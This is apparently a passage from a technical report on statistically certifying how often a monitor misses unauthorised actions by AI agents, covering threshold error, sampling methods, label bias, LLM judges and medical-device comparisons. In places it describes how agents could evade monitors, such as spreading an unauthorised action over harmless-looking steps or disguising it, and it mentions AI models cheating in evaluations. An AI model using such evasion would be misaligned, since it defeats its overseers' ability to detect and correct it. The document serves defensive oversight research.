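To set a threshold at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the company scores a set of negatives and puts the threshold near the score that one in a thousand of them exceeds. With 1,000 negatives, this is the highest score, so the threshold depends on a single transcript. The number k of negatives above a threshold varies by about √k from sample to sample, so the relative error in the false-alarm rate is about 1/√k. A relative error of 20% requires k = 25, which takes 25,000 negatives.

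| Negatives scored | Score used as the threshold | True false-alarm rate, 95% range | Recall of monitor B at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Highest | 0.003% to 0.37% | 4% to 36% |
| 5,000 | 5th highest | 0.03% to 0.20% | 14% to 29% |
| 25,000 | 25th highest | 0.065% to 0.14% | 19% to 26% |
| 100,000 | 100th highest | 0.08% to 0.12% | 20% to 24% |

The zero-failure rule needs fewer labels. It sets the threshold at the highest of 2,995 scores, which keeps the false-alarm rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. But thresholds set this way have an average false-alarm rate of only 0.033%. At that rate monitor B catches 14% of positives, compared with 22% at the 0.1% rate that the reviewers can handle.

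The company can draw the 25,000 transcripts from ordinary traffic and read only the highest-scoring ones, because at a base rate of one in 100,000 the whole sample contains an average of 0.25 positives. It also needs to check whether the high-scoring transcripts come from a few similar tasks, such as database migrations that users had requested, because that would make the threshold less precise than the table suggests.

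### How the error reaches the recall

Once the company has fixed a threshold, its positives measure the recall at that threshold directly, and errors in placing the threshold don't matter. They do matter if the company claims a recall "at a 0.1% false-alarm rate", or compares two monitors at that rate. The variance of the estimated recall R is then approximately

R(1−R)/m + s² × F(1−F)/n,

where m and n are the numbers of positives and negatives, F is the false-alarm rate and s is the slope of the ROC curve at that point. For monitor B the slope at 0.1% is 88, so an error of 0.01 percentage points in the false-alarm rate shifts the recall by almost a whole point.

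With 300 positives, the standard error of monitor B's recall is 2.4 percentage points if negatives are unlimited, 3.0 with 25,000 negatives, and 6.1 with 2,500. With only 2,500 negatives, adding more positives cannot reduce the standard error below 5.6 points.

The partial AUROC is the area under the ROC curve from a false-alarm rate of zero up to a chosen limit, so it doesn't rely on a single threshold. Dividing it by that limit gives the average recall over that range of false-alarm rates. For example, with a limit of 1%, this average is also the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative from the highest-scoring 1% of negatives.

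With this limit, monitor B has a partial AUROC of 38% and monitor C has 69%. Monitor A, which also has a full AUROC of 0.95, has only 7%. Random scores would give 0.5%. Some software rescales the result so that random scores give 50%, so a published value is hard to interpret unless the author states both the limit and the scale.

The limit on the false-alarm rate should be close to the rate at which the monitor will run. Storf and colleagues averaged recall at false-alarm rates up to 20%, which at the company would mean up to 2,000 false flags a day. A lower limit is more relevant, but the result then depends on fewer negatives. With 25,000 negatives and a limit of 1%, only the 250 highest-scoring negatives affect the result.

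### From a miss rate to misses per year

A miss rate is easier to judge as a number of missed incidents:

expected misses a year = transcripts a year × base rate × miss rate.

At a miss rate of 1%, the company can expect 0.37 misses a year, or about one every three years. The developer with 10 million runs a day has 36,500 positives a year and can expect 365 misses, or one a day.

Suppose this developer wants to show that it can expect fewer than one miss in ten years. It will see 365,000 positives in that time, so the miss rate must be below 1 in 365,000. By the zero-failure rule, showing this takes about 1.1 million positives without a miss, as many as the developer's real work produces in 30 years. However long the period or frequent the positives, showing that fewer than one miss is expected takes three times as many positives as the period will contain.

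### Limits known from software and cars

Software engineers reached the same conclusion decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers an aircraft system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. At that limit, the system's average time to failure is 10 billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

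Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process test inputs quickly. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Monitors partly fit this exception, because a developer can run many copies and score a year's transcripts in far less than a year. But someone must first find or create the positives. Butler and Finelli also note that testers must determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes much longer than running the program.

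Correcting a system after every failure doesn't remove the limit. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a command-and-control program that engineers repaired as it failed. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while the total test time rose almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. A company that rewrites its monitor after every miss should expect the same pattern.

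Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that demonstrating driverless cars' reliability in terms of injuries and deaths would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. The test fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far. They concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence.

### Starting with some confidence

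These calculations ignore everything known about a system before the test. A Bayesian analysis includes it, by starting from a prior distribution over failure rates and updating it with the results. Littlewood and Strigini give the probability that a system runs for a further time t after running for a time t₀ without failure:

[(b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t)]^a,

where a and b describe the prior belief. With a = 1 and b = 0, their version of complete ignorance, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Applied to the monitor, 300 positives without a miss would give an even chance of catching the next 300.

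Strong claims therefore depend on strong prior beliefs. Suppose engineers want to claim an even chance of a million failure-free hours but can test for only 1,000. With a = 1, b must be 999,000, which means that before the test they must already have believed in an even chance of 999,000 failure-free hours, so the test added almost nothing.

It is also hard to justify one complete prior distribution over another. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial prior belief and assumes the least favourable distribution compatible with it. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) provided a basis for this approach by formalising how an expert's uncertain claim can support a more cautious one.

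Suppose the company is 90% confident before the test that its monitor's miss rate is at most 0.1%, and wants to be 95% confident that it is below 1%. The least favourable prior puts the 90% at a miss rate of exactly 0.1% and the other 10% at exactly 1%. After n positives without a miss, the probability that the miss rate is below 1% is at least

0.9 × 0.999^n / (0.9 × 0.999^n + 0.1 × 0.99^n).

The Bayesian probability that the claim is true reaches 95% at 83 positives. If the company starts with 80% confidence, it needs 173 positives, and with 50% it needs 326, more than the 299 required by the zero-failure rule. Unlike the zero-failure rule's 95%, the Bayesian 95% is the probability that the claim is true, given the prior belief.

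The method fails if the initial confidence is unjustified, and a clean test may not reveal this. A record of similar systems can help justify that confidence. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if n earlier products all met the standard, an observer with no other information should give the next one a probability of (n+1)/(n+2) of meeting it. Eight successful monitors would therefore support the company's 90%. But the company would have to know that all eight had true miss rates of at most 0.1%, and that the new monitor resembles them.

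Even for the stronger claim of 0.1%, the least favourable prior places the company's 10% doubt just above that limit, where a clean test can hardly distinguish good monitors from bad ones. The company's confidence would stay at about 90% however many positives the monitor caught. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a researcher who reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem to include prior confidence similarly concludes that strong claims are still hard to prove.

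### Extrapolating from near misses

A test with no failures can still show how close the system came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to forecast how a model will behave on far more prompts than a developer can test. For each prompt, they estimate the probability p of a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether one occurred, and convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p). They then plot each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that this plot often approaches a straight line. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the worst of, say, 100,000 prompts.

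Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts that asked how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the line using 100 to 1,000 prompts and forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The larger sets always came from the same source as the smaller ones, so the tests didn't cover changes in how people use a model.

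The company could apply the same idea to its monitor, using the monitor's own scores. Suppose the threshold is 70 and all 1,000 test positives score above it. The ten lowest scores, which are invented, are

76.1, 77.4, 78.3, 78.8, 79.4, 79.6, 80.0, 80.3, 80.4 and 80.7.

About one positive in 1,001 should score below 76.1, two in 1,001 below 77.4, and so on. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these shares is

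ln(share of positives below a score) = −44.80 + 0.498 × score.

At the threshold of 70, this equals −9.9, which corresponds to a miss rate of 0.005%, or one in 20,000. The zero-failure rule would support only an upper limit of 0.3% on the miss rate. For the developer with 36,500 positives a year, the forecast is about two annual misses.

Ten scores give only a rough estimate of the slope. If the true line passes through the tenth-lowest score but is a third less steep, the miss rate is 0.03%, six times the forecast.

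A kind of failure that is missing from the sample can cause a larger error in the estimated miss rate. Suppose that in one of every 2,000 positives, the agent spreads an unauthorised action over many small steps that each look harmless, and the monitor scores these runs at about 40. A sample of 1,000 positives has a 61% chance of containing none of them. If it contains none, the ten lowest scores and the fitted line would be the same as above, but the true miss rate would be 0.055%, and the developer would have 20 misses a year instead of two. The zero-failure limit of 0.3% would still be correct, because it doesn't depend on how failures relate to near misses.

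Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analyse such errors mathematically. They split the error of Jones and colleagues' forecast into three main parts:

- Random error in the top scores, which usually makes the forecast too high.
- Curvature, if the true tail isn't a straight line, which can push the forecast either way.
- Rare kinds of input that are missing from the test, which make the forecast too low.

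They also tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring risk as the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tried. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

To address this, Schwarzer and Niekum retrain the model so that its risk scores follow the line more closely. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and a rare type of attack made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained no such attack, while the 891 prompts representing deployment usually contained at least one. Retraining reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 on new passwords. But the training data included the rare type of attack, so the experiment doesn't show that retraining would help with a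 type nobody has thought of.

### Sampling where failures are likely

Importance sampling deliberately tests too many of the cases in which failures are likely, then corrects for it. Suppose disguised actions make up 1% of real positives and the company expects most misses to be among them. It tests 200 disguised and 200 ordinary positives, and the monitor misses 20 of the disguised ones and none of the others. Disguised actions are 50 times as common in the test as in real work, so each counts for 1/50, or 0.02. The estimated miss rate is

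(20 × 0.02)/400 = 0.1%.

A random sample of 400 positives would have contained about four disguised actions, and most likely no misses at all.

The usual formula gives this estimate a standard error of only 0.02 percentage points. That is misleading for a certificate, because 200 ordinary positives without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of up to 1.5% on ordinary actions. Importance sampling very efficiently measures the failures that the tester expected, but it does much less to rule out other failures.

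Engineers limit this danger by drawing part of the sample from normal operation, as the company did with its 200 ordinary positives. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a procedure of this kind. It uses a statistical model to find the region where failures are likely, then calculates an upper bound on the overall failure rate. In tests on a simulated car and a simulated drone, the procedure gave tighter bounds than ordinary sampling. DNV stresses that the bound depends on how well the simulator and the assumed operating conditions match reality.

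In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) shift a language model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often. They then weight each answer by how probable it would have been from the original model. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Their results also show that checking one answer per request can miss many failures. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took only its most likely response. When they drew 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Harmless-looking changes in wording could alter the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to another.

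Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's weights. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of building an altered one. They regularly shift sampling effort towards unfinished answers that look more likely to become harmful.

#### Reaching a rare event in steps

A related method, splitting, breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one prompt in ten reaches a first level of severity, one in ten of those reaches a second, and so on, then one prompt in a million reaches the sixth. At each level, the tester keeps the most severe cases and generates variations of them.

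Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply this to models they can use only by sending prompts, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They estimate how often a model produces extremely long output, using as few as 200 evaluations. However, a second language model defines the range of prompts, and the estimates change substantially depending on which one is used. Eshra and colleagues therefore offer the results for comparing models under fixed conditions, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

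Splitting needs a measure of severity that rises gradually towards failure. A monitor's score may provide one if it falls steadily as a tester disguises an action more carefully. If one small change makes the score collapse, splitting has no intermediate levels to use.

#### Using activations when no failure can be found

Both importance sampling and splitting have to find some failures. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that this is sometimes impossible even when the probability is easy to estimate. For example, nobody can find an input that makes a cryptographic hash function give a chosen output. But the function's outputs look random, so the probability of any one output is one divided by the number of possible outputs.

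Wu and Hilton therefore also tried to estimate probabilities from a model's activations. They split each activation into two parts, assumed the parts were independent, and recombined them across samples. This turned 65,536 real samples into more than four billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare output.

The researchers tested the estimation methods on three small language models, estimating how often random inputs would make a particular token the most likely next one. The true probabilities, which they measured with about four billion runs, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Importance sampling gave the best estimates overall, followed by the activation method, and both beat ordinary sampling.

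In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that importance sampling often produced no examples of the rarest outputs and so estimated their probability as zero. The activation method tended to overestimate because the two parts it treats as independent aren't really independent. They developed a version of splitting that works on activations, and it was more accurate for two of the three models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the older activation method could score better because it tended to overestimate.

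A safety certificate should err toward overestimating risk, but a method that usually overestimates it can sometimes underestimate it, so its estimates aren't upper bounds. Its errors may also be different for a coding agent that takes hundreds of steps than for small models and single tokens.

#### Applying these methods to a monitor

These studies of language models estimate how often a model behaves badly, not how often a monitor misses it. The company could use the same methods to estimate how often the agent takes an unauthorised action that the monitor doesn't flag. Sampling realistic tasks would give the number of missed incidents per run, and multiplying by the number of runs per year would give the expected misses per year, with no separate estimate of the base rate. But to count these incidents, the company needs a way to recognise unauthorised actions that its monitor has missed.

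## Where the labels come from and what wrong labels cost

Reviewers normally read only the transcripts that a monitor flags, so they rarely see the ones it should have flagged. Suppose the company's monitor scores a million transcripts and flags 1,000, of which 100 are positive. Reviewers also check 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts and find no positives. By the zero-failure rule, up to 0.1% of the 999,000 unflagged transcripts, or about 1,000, could still be positive. The monitor may therefore have caught only 100 of about 1,100 positives, a recall of 9%.

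If reviewers keep finding no positives, they must check about 29,000 unflagged transcripts to show that recall on this million was at least 50%, 221,000 to show 90%, and 776,000 to show 99%.

### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when doctors confirm a diagnosis mainly in patients whose first test was positive. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals, and another that found it in 31 of 33 studies of coronary artery disease.

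The usual remedy is a correction by Begg and Greenes, which scales up the results from the patients who were checked. For a monitor, it is

corrected recall = A / (A + B),

where A is the number of flagged transcripts times the share of positives among the flagged ones that reviewers checked, and B is the same product for unflagged transcripts.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of these have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. The correction applies the cancer rate among biopsied patients in each group to the whole group. This gives an estimated 100 × 50/75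 = 67 cancers among patients with abnormal scans and 400 × 5/40 = 50 among those with normal scans, so the corrected recall is 67/117, or 57%.

The correction assumes that the decision to check a patient depended only on the scan result. It also becomes very unstable when the checks find few missed cases. In the same example, finding two missed cancers instead of five would give a recall of 77%, one would give 87%, and none would give 100%. The swing is larger in the company's case. With no positives among its 3,000 checks, the corrected recall is 100%, but a single positive would represent 333 in the whole set and lower it to 23%.

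The AUROC has the same weakness. Cronin and Vickers simulated a screening test with a true AUROC of 0.75 on 5,000 patients, 10% of whom were checked. The corrected AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.86 in the middle 95% of simulations, about as imprecise as an estimate from a study of 100 patients who had all been checked.

*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a correction for three screening tests, and a company that runs several monitors can apply a version of it. Three monitors produce eight combinations of flags. For each combination, the company estimates the share of positives separately and scales it up to all the transcripts with that combination. The transcripts that no monitor flagged are still the largest group, and their share of positives is still the hardest to estimate.

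A related bias appears when reviewers judge flagged and unflagged transcripts by different standards. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of blood clots in the lungs in which 131 patients had a first scan that was normal or nearly so. Only 57 of them had the reference test, and the researchers used a different standard for the other 74. Using a better standard for positive results than for negative ones makes a test look more accurate than it is. A company would make this mistake if people read the flagged transcripts carefully while a cheap language model quickly checked the rest.

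Testers can also look for missed positives by hand, without relying on the monitor. AISI did this when it used a language-model monitor to measure how often AI models cheat in its evaluations. It estimated the monitor's miss rate on cheating examples that people had found, but still treated the measured cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor might have missed some cases. People may also find mostly the more obvious examples, which a monitor is more likely to catch.

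### Choosing unflagged transcripts by score

Most unflagged transcripts have very low scores, so a random sample spends nearly all its labels on them. The company can instead divide the transcripts into groups by score and sample more heavily near the threshold. In this invented example, it labels 1,000 from each of three groups:

| Monitor's score | Unflagged transcripts | Labeled | Positives found | Estimated positives in the group |
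|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 90 |
| Middling | 90,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 90 |
| Low | 900,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The monitor missed an estimated 180 positives, so its recall is about 100/280, or 36%. If that estimate is right, a random sample of 3,000 would have had a 58% chance of containing no positives.

For a certificate, however, the random sample may be better because, as with importance sampling, labeling mainly where misses are likely does little to rule them out elsewhere. The low-scoring group has no positives among its 1,000 labels, but it could still contain about 2,700. If it does, recall could be as low as 3%.

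If positives are rare in every group, the company will get the most precise estimate from a fixed number of labels by making each group's sample proportional to the group's size times the square root of its share of positives. For example, if it guesses from a pilot that the shares are 1%, 0.1% and 0.001%, it should split 3,000 labels into about 410, 1,295 and 1,295. The split depends heavily on the guess for the lowest group, which is also the hardest to support.

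### What a wrong label does to the result

Even a small share of wrong labels can overwhelm a strict limit. If a share e of the labeled positives are really negatives, then on average

measured miss rate = (1−e) × true miss rate + e × (1 − false-alarm rate).

The last term appears because a good monitor doesn't flag harmless transcripts, so any that are wrongly labeled positive count as misses. If e is 1% and false alarms are rare, a perfect monitor has a measured miss rate of about 1%, and one that really misses 1% has a measured rate of about 2%. A measured rate of 1% is therefore weak evidence that the monitor misses anything. The perfect monitor would also pass the 299-positive test only about 5% of the time.

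Wrong labels also lower the measured AUROC. If 5% of the labeled positives are really negatives with typical scores, a true AUROC of 0.95 will be measured as about 0.93, which uses up the company's whole margin of 0.02.

Wrong labels that make a monitor look better than it is are more dangerous than those that make it look worse. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 real positives, of which 50 are so well disguised that the labellers mark them as negatives. If the monitor misses the same 50 and catches the other 950, its measured miss rate is zero, but its true miss rate is 5%. Labellers who overlook positives at random don't cause this bias, but people and monitors are likely to find some of the same transcripts difficult.

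Testers naturally recheck the transcripts that a monitor seems to have missed. This finds most of the harmless transcripts with positive labels, but it can't find the 50 disguised transcripts, which are labeled negative. It also gives testers a chance to explain away real misses. The company can reduce that risk by mixing the apparent misses with transcripts that the monitor caught and having someone relabel them all without seeing the scores.

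Labels matter just as much in the search for missed positives. If labellers wrongly call one harmless transcript in 1,000 positive, they will mislabel about three of the 3,000 unflagged transcripts. Scaling up from the sample turns those three errors into about 1,000 misses that never happened, so every positive found needs a second opinion.

### How many people should label a transcript

If labellers make mistakes independently, a majority vote among a few people removes most of them. With a 5% error rate per person, the majority of three is wrong 0.7% of the time and the majority of five 0.1%. The company can get the same result as three votes with an average of 2.1 labels per transcript by calling in a third person only when the first two disagree.

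But labellers' mistakes are rarely independent. If 1% of transcripts mislead most people who read them, adding more labellers makes the wrong answer more likely to win the vote on those transcripts, and the label error rate stays near 1%. A better remedy is to give labellers more information, such as a log of what the agent's commands changed.

Labellers can also disagree because the question has no clear answer. In the fictional table of transcripts, one agent deleted remote branches after a vague request to tidy up, and some labellers may think the request authorised the deletion. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) lists unclear instructions, too little training and the subjectivity of the task as possible causes of low agreement. The company can fix unclear instructions by deciding in advance what a vague request permits. If reasonable people still disagree, it should report the disputed transcripts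 separately, because a majority vote would hide the dispute.

Evaluations commonly have three to five people rate each item. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) tested whether that is enough in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, using safety ratings from 123 people on each of 350 conversations. They simulated two models by resampling the ratings, and altered one model's responses at random 30% of the time. When they measured accuracy against the most common label, they needed about 5,000 ratings to tell the models apart, with 40 people rating each conversation. With some measures that compare the full distribution of ratings, they needed only 1,000, with 100 people rating each of ten conversations.

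Pandita and colleagues found the opposite for a set of social media comments labeled for toxicity. One rater per comment was enough to compare accuracy, and adding comments helped more than adding raters. But the same people labeled all 20 comments in a batch, so each person's habits affected the whole batch. Accounting for this raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500.

These experiments compare models and don't certify a 1% limit, so their numbers don't apply directly. For a clear act, such as posting a private script to an outside website, two people and a tie-breaker are a reasonable start. For actions that depend on what the user meant, the company needs more people per transcript to learn how divided opinion is. In both cases, it should spread the labeling so that no one person's habits dominate.

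### Using a judge to get more labels

A judge, a language model that labels transcripts in place of a person, can label 100,000 of them at little cost. But because the judge makes errors, the share it marks as positive usually differs from the true share. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) illustrates this with a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. This judge would give a score of 60% to a model that is right half the time and 90% to one that is always right.

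If the judge's error rates are known, the company can correct for them. Let t be the share of failures that the judge marks as failures, and f the share of good items that it wrongly marks as failures. Then

true failure rate = (judge's failure rate − f) / (t − f).

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns this correction into a test for certifying that a language model's failure rate is below a limit. The company could use it on the runs that its monitor doesn't flag. Suppose it gives its agents tasks that tempt them to overstep, and wants to show that fewer than 1% of the unflagged runs contain an unauthorised action. That percentage is the failure rate in the test, and it differs from the monitor's miss rate. If 2% of all runs contained an unauthorised action, the monitor could miss 40% of those and still meet the limit.

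#### The corrected threshold

The test uses two sets of items. People and the judge both label a small set, which provides estimates of t and f. The judge alone labels a much larger set. If the true failure rate were exactly at the limit p, the judge would mark a share

L = f + (t − f) × p

of the large set as failures. The monitor passes the test only if the share that the judge actually marks is below a stricter threshold:

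c = L − 1.645 × √[L(1−L)/N + p² × t(1−t)/m₁ + (1−p)² × f(1−f)/m₀].

- N is the number of items that only the judge labels.
- m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of failures and good items in the human-labeled set.
- 1.645 gives 95% confidence.

The first term under the root is the random error in the large set. The other two come from uncertainty about t and f, and they shrink only with more human labels.

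Suppose the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly marks 2% of good items as failures. For a 1% limit, L is 0.02 + 0.88 × 0.01 = 2.88%. The company has 100,000 judge labels, and people have labeled 1,000 good items and 50 failures. It had to add most of the failures deliberately, since a random sample of 1,000 unflagged runs would contain only about ten at the limit. The three terms under the root are

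0.00000028 + 0.00000018 + 0.00001921 = 0.00001967,

so the threshold is 2.88% − 1.645 × 0.44% = 2.15%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the estimate of f. If the unflagged runs contained no failures at all, the judge would still mark about 2.0% of them, so the result would be close to the threshold.

| Method | Human labels | Judge labels | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0 | If it is 0.1% | If it is 0.5% |
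|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only, no failures allowed | 299 | 0 | 100% | 74% | 22% |
| People only, up to four failures | 913 | 0 | 100% | over 99% | 52% |
| Judge with estimated error rates | 1,050 | 100,000 | 63% | 56% | 26% |
| Judge with known error rates | 0 | 100,000 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

The company is more likely to certify a very good monitor with 299 correct human labels than with more than three times as many human labels combined with 100,000 judge labels. When the true rate is 0.5%, using the judge works slightly better than using the 299 human labels, but 913 human labels alone work better still. To have an 80% chance of passing a monitor with a 0.5% rate, the company would need people to label about 7,200 good items to calibrate the judge, compared with 1,941 human labels if it didn't use the judge.

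#### When a judge helps

Feng and colleagues give the condition under which their test has more power than the human labels alone, for large samples. If r is the true failure rate, the judge helps only if

(t − f)² > [p² × t(1−t)/r + (1−p)² × f(1−f)/(1−r)] / [r(1−r)].

For the company's judge and a true rate of 0.5%, the left side is 0.77 and the right side is 4.2. The left side can never exceed 1, so at this true rate no judge that wrongly marks 2% of good items could satisfy the condition, even if it caught every failure. A judge with perfect recall would have to wrongly mark fewer than about 0.5% of good items, and one that catches 90% of failures, fewer than about 0.22%. Roughly, the judge's false positives must be rarer than the failures it is counting.

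The condition is much easier to meet when failures are common. One of Feng and colleagues' simulations uses a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. At that limit and a true failure rate of 20%, even a judge that catches 90% of failures and marks 10% of good items as failures would help. In their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe answers, the test had considerably more power than one using human labels alone when the judge was good.

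If the company knew the judge's error rates exactly, 100,000 judge labels would be enough to pass a monitor with a true rate of 0.85% about 80% of the time, as the last row of the table shows. Feng and colleagues call the loss of power from estimating these rates the "Oracle Gap". They prove that their test always has less power than one with known error rates when the judge-labeled set is large. The company can narrow the gap by collecting more human labels, but it can't close it by adding judge labels.

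Feng and colleagues also warn that their formulas rely on bell-curve approximations, which can be inaccurate when failures are rare or the human-labeled set is very small. The company must choose its judge using separate data, for the same reason it must choose its monitor's threshold before the test.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to combine the two sets is prediction-powered inference, which doesn't estimate t and f. It starts from the human result and adjusts it:

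failure rate in the human labels + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the human-labeled set).

If the judge marks failures at a higher rate in the large set than in the small one, the small set was probably easier than average, so the estimate goes up. The judge's bias affects both sets equally and cancels out, provided they come from the same population.

The original method sets λ to 1. With the company's judge and a true failure rate of 0.5%, this would make the variance about four times as large as with human labels alone, because the judge's false positives add more noise than its correct labels remove. A later version, PPI++, uses the λ that minimizes the variance, here about 0.18. A thousand random human labels would then give as precise an estimate as about 1,190 would without the judge. If the judge wrongly marked only 0.2% of good items as failures, the same thousand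 labels would give as precise an estimate as about 2,600 without it.

PPI++ is therefore the safer choice when the judge may be poor. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, prediction-powered methods usually had more power than their own test, especially with poor judges, though neither approach matched the test with known error rates. Feng and colleagues argue that their test is still useful because it shows what kinds of mistakes the judge makes.

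The standard PPI++ test has a serious fault when the limit is strict. If people find no failures in the small set, the formulas set both λ and the standard error to zero, and the monitor passes however few human labels there are. With 100 human labels and a true failure rate exactly at the 1% limit, this happens 37% of the time, although the test should pass such a monitor at most 5% of the time. When people find no failures, the company should use the zero-failure rule instead.

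In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) try to get more from a few human labels by using them to calculate a plausible range for the judge's error rates, then limiting the rates to that range. They also group the items by the judge's confidence and estimate error rates for each group. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. But the method allows some bias to reduce variance, which is risky for a certificate, even though it is reasonable for an estimate.

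Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were even smaller. A company's judge may be more accurate than its monitor, because a judge can take longer over each transcript and see logs that the monitor doesn't. That is a good reason to use one, but the company needs human labels to show that the judge is more accurate.

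#### A judge's errors differ between models

Those human labels may not carry over from one monitored model to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges mark two language models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, t − f was 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on the other's, barely better than guessing. (Fiedler's t is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, but the difference is the same either way.)

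When two models share one calibration, any difference in the judge's error rates between them biases the comparison, and dividing by a small t − f magnifies the bias. In Fiedler's study, one such comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. A company that tests its monitor on six models should therefore calibrate the judge on human labels from each. It can share one calibration later if the error rates prove stable across the models, but it needs labels from every model to check this.

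### Synthetic positives

Real unauthorised actions are scarce, so most large test sets have to use synthetic positives, which testers create on purpose. Their labels can be very reliable because the testers know what they put in. But synthetic positives reflect the testers' idea of how an agent would overstep, which may differ from what agents actually do. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI miss rates for a single monitor that ranged from 0.2% to 23% solely because the testers produced the positives in different ways.

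Suppose the company's monitor catches all 2,995 synthetic positives in a test, which puts its miss rate on actions of that kind below 0.1%. If 10% of real unauthorised actions are unlike anything in the test, the monitor could miss all of them, making its true miss rate as high as 10.1%. To claim a miss rate of at most 1%, the company would have to know that less than about 0.9% of real unauthorised actions are unlike those in the test, and it can't learn that from synthetic positives.

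If a monitor catches all 50 real positives in a representative sample, that shows with 95% confidence only that its miss rate is below 5.8%. Fifty real positives are also too few to check whether synthetic ones are realistic. If the monitor misses 1% of synthetic positives and 5% of real ones, a test at the 5% significance level would detect the difference less than half the time.

The company could instead argue that its synthetic positives are harder to catch than real ones, so the measured miss rate is an upper limit on the real miss rate. This argument can be convincing for a particular kind of action, if the testers have tried hard to defeat the monitor and can explain why an agent would do no better. It is much less convincing for kinds of action that the testers haven't thought of. Using 100,000 synthetic positives instead of 299 wouldn't solve this problem, because no sample size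 removes uncertainty about whether the positives resemble real ones.

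## What AI developers report, compared with medical device practice

Radiologists use computer-aided detection programs, which do much the same job as the company's monitor. The programs mark parts of a scan that may show disease, and a doctor decides what to do about each mark. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews these programs before they go on sale, so their makers must produce evidence that they work.

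### What a medical device maker has to show

A federal regulation covers programs that look for breast cancer, lung nodules and tooth decay. It requires the maker to specify its test methods in advance and to show that the program improves doctors' performance in the population it is meant for. The test must also include enough cases from important groups of patients to calculate a confidence interval for each group.

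FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) gives non-binding advice on how to meet these requirements. The usual test is a multi-reader, multi-case (MRMC) study, in which the same radiologists read scans with and without the program. FDA recommends that the maker write down its hypothesis, success criteria and statistical analysis beforehand, including what it will do if the analysis's assumptions fail. The maker should justify the number of cases and readers. Its confidence intervals should account for variation between readers and between cases and, where appropriate, for uncertainty about the correct diagnosis.

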